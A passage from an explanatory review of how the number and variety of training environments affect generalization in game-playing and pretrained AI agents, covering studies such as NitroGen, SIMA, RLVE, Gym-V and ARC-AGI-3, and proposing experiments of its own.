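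Within 10 million steps, MR.Q matched or beat Newt, an earlier agent that plans ahead with a learned model, in all ten domains. It also beat Newt on unseen tasks, both zero-shot and after brief fine-tuning. Both agents trained on the same domains, so the comparison shows that a better learner gets more out of a broad training set. It does not test whether training on fewer domains would have made either agent worse on the new tasks. The domains were more alike than Gato's, since their tasks shared a format for observations and actions, and each task came with a written instruction.

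### Learning from a thousand commercial games

Commercial video games test transfer more severely than new levels do. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that a new game may change the objective and the meaning of each action as well as the scenery, so success on unseen levels does not show that a policy transfers between games. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than 8,300 hours of human play and reported that it could compete with people at a variety of 3D games. This result measures skill at many games, but a test of transfer requires a game that was missing from training.

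*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) ran such a test with a model that has no language component. The model learned to imitate players in 40,000 hours of internet video from more than 1,000 games. Ordinary videos do not record which buttons the player pressed, so the researchers looked for ones with an on-screen picture of the gamepad that lights up as the player uses it. A separate network read the button presses from this picture with 96% accuracy. The researchers then hid the picture so that the model could not copy the button presses from it.

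NitroGen takes one frame as input and outputs the next 16 actions. It cannot plan far ahead or follow instructions, and adding earlier frames to the input did not help. Without fine-tuning, it completed a fair share of 30 tasks in ten games. Some of these games have fixed levels that may have appeared in its training videos, while others generate a new world each time. Its performance did not differ significantly between the two groups, which suggests that it had learned more than particular layouts, although the videos may have included the same games.

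To test transfer, Magne and colleagues left one game out of the pretraining data, then fine-tuned NitroGen on a limited amount of recorded play from that game. They compared it with a network with the same architecture trained from scratch on the same recordings. They did this for two games, an isometric roguelike and a 3D action role-playing game.

| Held-out game | Tasks | Relative improvement from pretraining |
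|---|---|---|
| Roguelike | Average over different amounts of data | 10% |
| Action role-playing game | Average over different amounts of data | 25% |
| Action role-playing game, 30 hours of data | Combat | 52% |
| Action role-playing game, 30 hours of data | Navigation | 25% |
| Action role-playing game, 30 hours of data | Mechanics peculiar to the game | 5% |

These are relative figures, so an improvement of 10% would raise a success rate of 40% to 44%. They also measure performance after fine-tuning, not zero-shot play. *Game-TARS* (2025) reports zero-shot scores near or above human level in most of the unseen browser games tested, but its model was also trained on written reasoning.

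Pretraining helped NitroGen more when the new game resembled the ones it had trained on. Action role-playing games made up 34.9% of the video, more than any other genre, so the network had trained on many similar fights and landscapes even when one such game was left out. The roguelike's appearance and rules were less common in the data, and pretraining helped less there. Within the role-playing game, pretraining helped most with combat, which works similarly across the genre, and hardly at all with mechanics specific to that game.

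## What counts of levels and tasks can and cannot show

OpenAI measured CoinRun's breadth in levels, DeepMind measured the Adaptive Agent's in tasks, and NitroGen counted commercial games. Rival interpretations of these experiments differ first on whether there is a definite number of environments an agent needs. On one interpretation, agents generalize once they have enough levels, so experiments can find the number for each game. On the other, agents learn only what the generator varies, so a number means little without a description of how the levels differ.

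### Episodes, tasks and rules

The number of levels is a better measure of an agent's training data than hours of play. *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats each level as one training example in ordinary machine learning, because the same actions in the same level always have the same result. On this account, an agent that plays one level 20,000 times has only one training example.

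Researchers can also add things other than levels. In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of scaling. The last column shows how their definitions apply to games.

| Kind of scaling | What grows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | Recorded play on much the same tasks | More episodes on the same 500 CoinRun levels |
| Task | Goals, constraints and starting conditions, under fixed rules | New CoinRun levels, new XLand goals |
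| Environment | Sets of rules: the available actions, how the world responds, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets | The Adaptive Agent's production rules, Gato's domains |

Their position is that only the third kind prepares an agent for worlds with unfamiliar rules. To exclude environments that differ only in their code, they define a distance between environments E and E':

$$d(E, E') = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi} D\big(P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E),\; P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E')\big)$$

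Here z_{1:H} is the record of the agent's observations, actions and feedback over H steps, and D measures the difference between two probability distributions. The distance between two environments is the largest D that any policy in the set Π produces. If it is zero, no policy in Π can distinguish the environments, and they count as one.

Counting only levels or tasks that are a positive distance apart removes duplicates, but it doesn't show which differences matter. Repainting a wall changes what the agent observes, so it produces a positive distance even if the best actions stay the same. The line between a task and an environment also depends on how a researcher describes the game. A production rule that never changes during an episode can be treated as part of the starting state, so a new rule is then a new starting state. Two researchers could therefore describe the same training set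 as one environment with 1,000 tasks or as 1,000 environments.

### A million levels from twenty choices

Suppose a generator makes 20 independent choices with two options each, such as whether the floor is ice or stone and whether the enemies walk or fly. It can produce 2^20, or 1,048,576, levels. An agent that memorizes a separate solution for each level has to train on all of them. An agent that learns about each choice separately has only 40 options to learn, and ten random levels have about a 96% chance of including all 40.

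An agent can see every option without learning what each one does. In ten levels, ice may appear only with flying enemies, so the agent cannot tell which of them made a jump fail. If the effects of the choices simply add up, 21 well-chosen levels can separate them: one basic level and 20 others that each change a single choice. If pairs of choices also interact, there are 190 more effects to learn, which raises the number of levels to 211. If the right move depends on all 20 choices at once with no regular pattern, the agent needs all million levels.

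A learner may need 21 levels or a million from the same generator, depending on how the game works and what the learner can exploit. Adding a 21st binary choice would double the number of possible levels, but in the simplest case the learner would have only one more thing to learn.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reports that XLand 2.0 allows more than 10^40 tasks. The Adaptive Agent's larger training pool held 25 billion, which is at most about 2.5 in every 10^30. The agent had seen almost none of the space but did well on new tasks from the same generator, so it must have reused what it had learned about objects, rules and terrain. The tiny fraction is therefore not a weakness. However, training on the 25 billion tasks did not teach the agent to push one object with another, so the size of the pool is not much of an achievement.

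### When a limited number is enough

Theorists have asked what environments must have in common for an agent to generalize efficiently. An obvious answer is that they should be similar, but Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, proved that similarity can be insufficient. They constructed a family of environments with identical dynamics and only slightly different rewards. Each environment is easy to solve by itself, and one policy is optimal from the starting state in all of them. Yet in the worst case, the number of actions an algorithm must try before it finds a policy that does well on average grows at least in proportion to

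$$\min\{|A|^H,\; 2^d\}$$

where |A| is the number of possible actions, H is the length of an episode, and d is the number of features that describe a state and action. With two actions, 20 steps and at least 20 features, this is about a million. The environments form a branching tree of possible paths, and the differences in reward are just large enough to hide the path that works everywhere. The proof lets the algorithm draw as many environments as it likes at no cost, so a shortage of environments is not the obstacle.

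Malik and colleagues also found a condition under which a limited number is enough. One policy must be nearly optimal from every state in every environment, not only from the start. An algorithm can then choose one action at a time. At each step, it samples n environments, estimates how well each action would turn out in each of them, and keeps the action with the best average. The number they use is

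$$n = \frac{H^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{2H|A|}{\delta}$$

Here ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best possible average, on a scale where the maximum return is 1, and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. For 20 steps, 15 actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, n is about 376,000 at each step. Halving ε quadruples n. The formula does not include the total number of environments the generator could produce.

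Malik and colleagues' result applies to what they call a toy setting, which is very different from CoinRun. Every environment must have the same states and the same predictable dynamics, so only the rewards can differ, and walls cannot move from one level to the next. The algorithm produces a fixed list of actions, much like the Brute's on Atari. The result also gives only a sufficient number of training environments, which may be far more than necessary.

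Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, studied agents that adapt to a new task as they play. Their method estimates the distribution of tasks from n examples, then trains the agent on the estimated distribution. The agent's expected loss, compared with the best possible adaptive agent, is at most

$$C\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$$

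where C does not depend on n, α (at most 1) describes how smooth the distribution is, and d is now the number of dimensions along which tasks vary. With α = 1 and ignoring the logarithm, halving this limit takes 8 times as many tasks if they vary in one dimension, and 4,096 times as many if they vary in ten.

In one test case, an agent has to find a hidden goal on a semicircle. There are infinitely many possible goals, but a single number, the angle, describes each one. Agents trained on 10 goals did badly on 50 new ones, while a standard method trained on 40 was close to optimal. With 20 or 30 goals, adding imagined tasks from the estimated distribution gave a modest improvement. Forty tasks can therefore represent an infinite number if the tasks differ in only one simple way. It is much less clear how many numbers it would take to describe XLand's terrain, objects and rules.

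An agent can need even fewer training contexts when the game changes smoothly from one context to the next. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) describes a method that estimates how a game's dynamics and rewards change near a training context, then generates extra experience for nearby contexts. The method is better suited to settings like an object's weight, where a small change has a small effect, than to mazes, where moving one wall can block the only route.

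For some families of environments, no number of training environments is enough for a perfect zero-shot policy. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a proof that an agent in these families cannot find the best policy for each environment without practising on it, but can if it gets a few tries. The number of training environments an agent needs therefore also depends on whether the test allows practice.

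### Not knowing which game it is

In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue that training on few levels creates a problem that ordinary reinforcement learning does not account for. Their example is a robot zookeeper looking for the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map. The robot learns to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. If it reads only 90% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows is the better strategy in new zoos, even though it was worse in every training zoo.

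The map contains all the information the robot needs, but the robot doesn't know how to interpret every new map. Several ways of reading maps fit its training equally well, and it cannot tell which of them is right. Ghosh and colleagues describe this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem in which the agent cannot see the full state. The hidden part is which of the possible games the agent is playing. They call it the epistemic POMDP, because it comes from the agent's lack of knowledge. If the agent's initial assumptions are sound, its expected return in the test is

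$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\,[J_M(\pi)]$$

where D is the training experience, P(M | D) is the probability of game M given that experience, and J_M(π) is the return of policy π in M. The best policy does well on average across all the games that might be the real one.

Suppose an agent has to name the object in a picture and can keep guessing until it is right. For a new picture, its training supports three labels, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An agent that always repeats its best guess fails half the time, however many guesses it gets. An agent that eliminates wrong answers always succeeds, and needs on average

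$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 3 = 1.7$$

guesses. An agent without memory cannot eliminate anything, so it should guess at random. The best it can do is to choose each label in proportion to the square root of its probability, which takes about 2.9 guesses on average.

Ghosh and colleagues ran this task with small pictures of clothing. A DQN agent learned to repeat the same label, because one guess was always enough on the training pictures. Two altered versions did better on new pictures, one that guessed at random after a first mistake and one that used elimination. All three performed equally well in training, so the training score could not show which strategies were better.

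How many levels an agent needs depends partly on whether it can eliminate wrong answers. When classifying pictures, more training pictures would make its first guess more accurate, but an agent that eliminates wrong answers can succeed without them. Eliminating wrong answers may also help explain why added randomness worked well in CoinRun, but Ghosh and colleagues proved that randomness can fail badly if it does not reflect what the agent is unsure about.

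Ghosh and colleagues built a practical method, LEEP, which trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalizes disagreement between them. The combined policy favours any action to which at least one of the four assigns a high probability. With 200 training levels per game, LEEP clearly beat PPO on new levels of Procgen's Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it on BigFish. With only 50 levels of Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell below its starting value during training, while LEEP's did not. They acknowledge that four policies give only a crude estimate of the agent's uncertainty.

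### Thresholds in supervised learning

Some experiments have found a threshold number of training tasks above which a network switches from memorizing to generalizing. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) created tasks from one set of handwritten digits by scrambling the images and shuffling the labels differently for each task. A Transformer read labelled examples from one task and then had to label the next image, without any change to its weights.

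When trained on few tasks, the network memorized them and gained nothing from the examples. When trained on more, it used the examples to identify which familiar task it was facing. A large enough network trained on at least 8,192 tasks learned new tasks from their examples. After 99 examples, it correctly labelled 74% of digits in new scramblings and 62% of images of clothing, which it had never trained on. It correctly labelled only 19% of photographs from the CIFAR10 collection, where guessing would give 10%.

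*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar switch in a simpler problem. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, which the network had to infer from up to 16 noisy examples to predict the next value. The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 training tasks. Further training on the same tasks made the network more specialized in them when there were fewer tasks than this, but brought it closer to the best method for all possible tasks when there were more.

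That threshold depended on the network, its training and the length of the hidden list. A smaller network switched somewhere between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also lowered the threshold, though it made predictions worse. When Raventós and colleagues lengthened the hidden list from 8 numbers to 16 and then 32, the threshold roughly doubled each time, even though the space of possible tasks grew exponentially. Rimon and colleagues' formula grows far faster, but it gives an upper limit for a different method.

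In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) studied a small Transformer in which one part learned to memorize while another learned to generalize. They concluded that the outcome depended on which part learned faster, not on whether the network ran out of room to memorize. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) finds two thresholds. The first depends on speed, because memorizing takes longer when there are more tasks while generalizing does not. The second probably depends on the network's capacity.

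All four studies used supervised learning, so none of their thresholds applies directly to a game. Each training example came with the correct answer, and the network's behaviour had no effect on what it saw next. A game-playing agent has to find rewards, and on some tasks it may never find any. The tasks in each study were also variations on a single problem. The 8,192 tasks in Kirsch and colleagues' experiment all came from the same digits, so they are more like CoinRun levels than different games.

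### Step budgets and small gaps

If memorizing and generalizing progress at different speeds, the number of levels an agent needs also depends on how long it trains. Most experiments fix the number of steps, so an agent with more levels gets less practice on each. Stopping early can make a small set of levels look sufficient, because the agent has not had time to memorize it. It can also make a large set look useless. Kirsch and colleagues limited training to 50,000 steps and found that, with too many tasks, the network never got past an early plateau where it learned almost nothing. Processing more tasks in each step shortened the plateau, and so did making one arrangement of labels more common than the rest.

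An agent that plays badly everywhere can also have a small generalization gap, so Keshari proposed in September 2026 that researchers compare every score with the score from random play on the same levels. The table shows results for PPO agents after 8 million steps on 200 levels of each game.

| Game | Random play, unseen levels | Agent, unseen levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | −0.23 |
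| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 0.02 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 1.54 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 1.55 |

Heist and Miner have almost the same gap, but on new levels the agent scores five times as much as random play in Miner and no better than random play in Heist. CoinRun's gap is close to zero, but that doesn't show that 200 levels are enough. An agent that cannot see the screen can earn about 5 points in CoinRun, so a score of 5.72 shows very little skill. OpenAI's agents, which trained for 32 times as long, had a large gap even with 500 levels.

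StarPilot's generalization gap rose from −0.23 to 2.11 when training continued to 25 million steps on the same number of levels. The longer runs also used more copies of the game in parallel, so the extra steps may not be the only cause.

Keshari also examined the published code of 12 Procgen projects. Eleven tested agents on unseen levels. The standard agents in all 11 sampled their actions, but the testing code in nine of them never explicitly specified sampling. Six reported a running average collected during training, which combines results from several versions of the agent. The selection of test levels can also matter. In one comparison of two networks on Heist, the difference on unseen levels was statistically significant with one random selection of levels but not with another.

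These findings come from one algorithm on eight of the 16 games, at the easier setting, and Keshari does not claim that any published result is wrong. But they show that the gap alone cannot establish how many levels are enough. Random play is also a weak baseline, and the score of an agent that plays without seeing the screen would be a stricter one.

### The same number of tasks, divided differently

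An experiment that kept the number of tasks constant and changed what they consist of could separate the rival views. For example, researchers could build four pools of 10,000 tasks in a simulator like XLand 2.0:

| Layouts | Sets of goals and rules | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

One set of goals and rules would appear in all four pools, so that every agent could take the same test on new layouts. A second test would use new rules made of familiar parts, and a third would use rules that include a part the generator never produces, such as a new relation between objects. Training would continue until scores stopped improving. The researchers would then repeat the experiment with a stronger learner, and again with tasks selected by a curriculum.

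| View | Expected result |
|---|---|
| More levels | The pool with 10,000 layouts does best, even under new rules |
| More kinds of task | Pools with many sets of rules do best under new rules |
| A better learner | Changing the learner affects scores more than changing the pool |
| Better chosen tasks | Adding the curriculum affects scores more than changing the pool |
| Only what the generator varies | Each pool helps most with what it varied, and all agents fail the third test |

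The Adaptive Agent's larger task pool had more of everything, so it did not allow this comparison. Korniak and colleagues came closer by comparing eight scenes with eight objects, but they started from a pretrained robot model.

The third test needs the most care. If the new part of a rule is hidden, even an ideal agent could not know it in advance, so agents should get several tries. The researchers would also need to train an agent directly on the test tasks to confirm that they are solvable. If agents scored clearly above both random play and an agent that cannot see the screen, the result would count against the sceptical view. A failure would be harder to interpret, since a better learner might still succeed with the same 10,000 tasks.

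## Whether the record applies to agents built on pretrained models

An agent trained on CoinRun starts with random weights. It has to learn from reward alone what a saw looks like, how to jump, and that reaching the coin is worthwhile. Many newer agents start from a model pretrained on text and images from the internet, so they may need fewer training environments.

The case for this view is that pretraining supplies much of what the early agents had to learn from their levels. If pretraining has taught a model what a campfire looks like and that fires need wood, the model doesn't have to learn either by trial and error. Training on games only has to connect this knowledge to the controls, which might take a handful of games.

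The opposing argument is that acting is a separate skill, which a pretrained model learns only for the kinds of situation it practises. If so, a model trained on a narrow range of environments would fail on new tasks, and adding more kinds of environment would help, as it did for agents trained from scratch. Korniak and colleagues' robot arm fits this view, because its pretrained model got worse at handling new objects after practising with only one or four.

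Both sides can agree that variety matters, because the internet text and images used in pretraining are extremely varied. They differ on how varied an agent's training environments still need to be after that.

### SIMA and the game left out

*Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) introduced DeepMind's SIMA, an agent that follows short written instructions in 3D games, such as "go to the spaceship". It receives only the instruction and the screen image, and it acts through a keyboard and mouse. SIMA learned by imitating human players in commercial games and research simulators. Its two image networks were pretrained, one to match pictures with text and the other to predict video.

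The researchers tested several versions on 1,485 tasks in seven environments. The table compares three of the versions, with the specialists' score set to 100.

| | Trained to act in one environment | Trained to act in many |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained image networks | Specialists: 100 | Main agent: 167 on average |
| Image network trained from scratch | Not tested | Clearly below the main agent overall |

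The main agent beat the specialist in all seven environments, so training on other games helped even when both agents had pretrained image networks. The benefit of pretraining was statistically significant in only four of the seven, and the version without it also used a different type of image network. Gato's pretraining on text and images also had mixed effects.

To test generalization, the researchers left out one environment at a time, trained an agent on the others, and tested it zero-shot on the one left out. These agents almost always did better than an agent that received no instructions, and a few matched the specialist. In some cases the image networks had already been trained on pictures from the left-out game. That was not the case for Goat Simulator 3, where the zero-shot agent still did about as well as the specialist, although the specialist had relatively little data to learn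 from.

The zero-shot agents and the specialists had similar scores, but the zero-shot agents were good at things that many games share, such as walking down a hill or picking up an object of a given colour, while the specialists were better at interactions specific to their game. NitroGen later showed the same pattern.

### A language model at the core

*SIMA 2* (2025) describes a successor to SIMA built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a Google model that handles text and images. The agent trained in ten environments, first by imitating people and then by reinforcement learning. DeepMind tested it on two games it had never trained on, Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA.

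The original SIMA completed two of 50 kinds of Minecraft task, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 completed 26. In ASKA, the original could do little beyond opening the map or picking up a nearby object, while SIMA 2 completed a variety of harder tasks. People who had never played these games succeeded in about 19% of first attempts on a selection of the Minecraft tasks and 32% in ASKA. These percentages are shares of attempts, so they can't be compared directly with the 26 kinds of task SIMA 2 completed.

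Some of SIMA 2's successes clearly draw on pretraining. It follows instructions in French and Mandarin, although all its game training was in English. In The Gunk, an adventure game with a suction tool unlike anything in its training games, it used the on-screen words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" to infer that it should hold down the mouse button. An agent that starts with random weights would have to find the right button by trial and error.

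But pretraining was not enough by itself. Without game training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded in only 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0%, despite considerable work on their prompts. Game training also weakened other skills. In relative terms, SIMA 2 scored 15.4% lower than the original Gemini model on a mathematics test and 19.5% lower on a science test.

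The two versions of SIMA differ in their training data and methods as well as in the language model, so the improvement can't all be attributed to pretraining. Minecraft is also an easy test, because the internet is full of advice about it. ASKA is newer and less familiar, but like several of the training games, it involves gathering, crafting and fighting. DeepMind did not vary the number of training games, so the results don't show whether three would have been enough or whether 50 would have worked much better.

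### From one environment to 256

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, varied the number of training environments. They built 400 environments for language models, each a program that generates one type of problem and checks the answers. The problems are written puzzles and calculations rather than games, but the design closely resembles the earlier experiments with generated levels. They held out 50 environments for testing and trained models on four sets of increasing size, each containing the previous one.

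| Training environments | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Multiplication |
| 4 | Also division, sorting and a number game |
| 16 | Also 12 others, such as finding the shortest path |
| 256 | Also 240 others |

The experiments used four pretrained models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Each larger set of training environments improved every model's accuracy on the held-out environments. The multiplication environment alone could generate unlimited problems, so having more problems of one type did not replace training on more types.

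Zeng and colleagues cite the Procgen paper as a precedent, but the parallel is loose. Procgen's experiments counted levels within one game, while Zeng and colleagues counted different kinds of problem. Their result is closer to the XLand designers' argument that goals and rules have to vary too.

The choice of problems also mattered. Each environment starts with its easiest problems and adds harder ones once the model correctly answers at least 90% of the hardest problems in its current range. With all 256 environments, this worked better than a fixed range of difficulty, even though the fixed range included every level the adaptive version reached.

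In a larger test, the researchers took a model that had stopped improving on a collection of about 136,000 problems and trained it on all 400 environments. Its average score on six standard tests of mathematics, coding and logic rose by 3.37 percentage points. Further training on the old collection raised the score by 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computing. The larger gain may also reflect the new environments' fresh problems and adaptive difficulty, so the experiment with nested sets is better evidence about the effect of breadth.

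Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, kept the number of problems constant instead. They trained a pretrained model either on 20,000 problems that required writing a program from examples, or on 5,000 of these plus 5,000 from each of three other environments. In those three, the model had to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or find an input that makes a test fail. The mixed set led to better results on mathematics, which neither set contained. On coding tests, it led to slightly worse results when the model had one attempt and better results when it had ten.

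These two studies are good evidence that pretrained models still benefit from more kinds of environment. But neither includes a model without pretraining, which could not read the problems, so they can't show whether pretraining reduces the number of environments needed.

### Transfer between games and puzzles

Adding environments can also do harm. Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Gym-V*, built 179 generated environments for models that take images as input. In one experiment, they took a pretrained model, trained it further on one of four games and tested it on all four. The games were FrozenLake, where the player crosses a grid without falling into holes; 2048, where the player slides numbered tiles together; Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes into place; and Minesweeper.

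| Trained on | FrozenLake | 2048 | Minesweeper | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the games | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| FrozenLake | 97.7 | −2.5 | 7.6 | 14.1 |
| 2048 | 26.0 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 12.5 |
| Minesweeper | 45.3 | 1.2 | 42.4 | 15.1 |
| Sokoban | 35.7 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 31.8 |

Training on one game improved the score on another in 11 of 12 cases, more consistent transfer than Gato achieved. Most gains were small compared with those from practising the game itself, except in FrozenLake. Some of the improvement may not reflect game skills. The untrained model scored close to zero on three of the games, so practice on any game may have taught it basics such as how to read a board and give a valid move.

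The exception was training on FrozenLake, which lowered the score on 2048 by 2.7 points. Meng and colleagues suggest that FrozenLake teaches cautious, local moves, whereas 2048 requires reorganizing the whole board.

They also trained the model on six categories of puzzle, one at a time, and tested it on held-out environments from all six. Training on geometry helped least, and it lowered the score on combinatorial puzzles from 7.5 to 4.1, perhaps because many geometry problems require only a single quantity that the model can estimate from the picture. The researchers concluded that varied categories transfer well and narrow ones can hurt. They ranked each category by its total improvement across all six tests, which includes improvement on its own kind of puzzle. That accounts for half the total for cognition, the top category, but geometry ranks last even without it.

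The number of environments did not explain the ranking. Cognition had only 10 environments but a larger total improvement than graph problems, which had 23. The variety of tasks within a category may matter more, but the researchers suggested this after seeing the results and did not measure it.

Pretraining also helps because a model can use written rules in place of some experience. In Sokoban, the model improved steadily when its prompt included the rules, but barely improved without them.

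### Unfamiliar games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) removes that help. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests of general intelligence, hired developers to create small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

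The designers wanted each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. They tested pairs of games and considered two too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Scores depend on how many actions a player needs compared with people. Human players could solve all the games, while the leading AI models scored below 1% in March 2026.

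Scores then rose quickly. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on a version adapted to OpenAI's models.

The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that these changes had greatly raised an earlier model's scores. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores therefore comes from memory, not training.

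These results are strong evidence that agents can cope with unfamiliar rules. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. The Adaptive Agent also discovered hidden rules, but only in the simulator where it had trained.

Even a perfect score doesn't show how broad a model's training had to be. Suppose one developer trains a model on text, code and a few unrelated games, while another trains one on a million small generated grid games that resemble the test. Both models might score 100%, the first by adapting to new rules and the second because it had already trained on most of them.

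*ARC-AGI-3* raises this problem with the foundation's two earlier tests, which used grid puzzles. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes that leading models had such dense training, whether or not their developers intended it. As evidence, it cites Gemini 3 Deep Think, which correctly used the puzzles' code for colours in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned it. This doesn't show that anyone trained GPT-6 Astra on imitations of the new games, but the score alone isn't enough to rule it out.

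### The same sweep with and without pretraining

An experiment that varied both pretraining and the number of environments could show whether training in other games helps a pretrained agent less than one without pretraining. SIMA came closest, but it lacked an agent with neither pretraining nor training in other games, which this comparison requires.

Researchers could extend SIMA's design to sets of, say, 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 games. For each set, they would train one agent from a pretrained model and another with the same network but random weights, then test both on the same held-out games. Let N(s) be the smallest number of training games with which an agent reaches a score of s on the held-out games. The ratio

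$$\frac{N_{\text{random}}(s)}{N_{\text{pretrained}}(s)}$$

would then measure how much breadth pretraining replaces. If the pretrained agent reached a given score with 16 games and the other needed 256, the ratio would be 16. A ratio near 1 would mean that pretraining saved nothing.

The ratio might well depend on the score. SIMA's zero-shot agents did best at skills that many games share, so pretraining could replace a lot of breadth at low scores but much less at high scores, which require an agent to master unusual mechanics.

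The held-out games would have to be new, so that the pretraining data could not include descriptions of them. Both agents would also need to train until their scores stopped rising, because the agent that starts from random weights has more to learn and would be at a disadvantage if training ended early. If that agent never matched the pretrained agent's score, however many games it trained on, that would be strong evidence that pretraining provides something that additional training games cannot.
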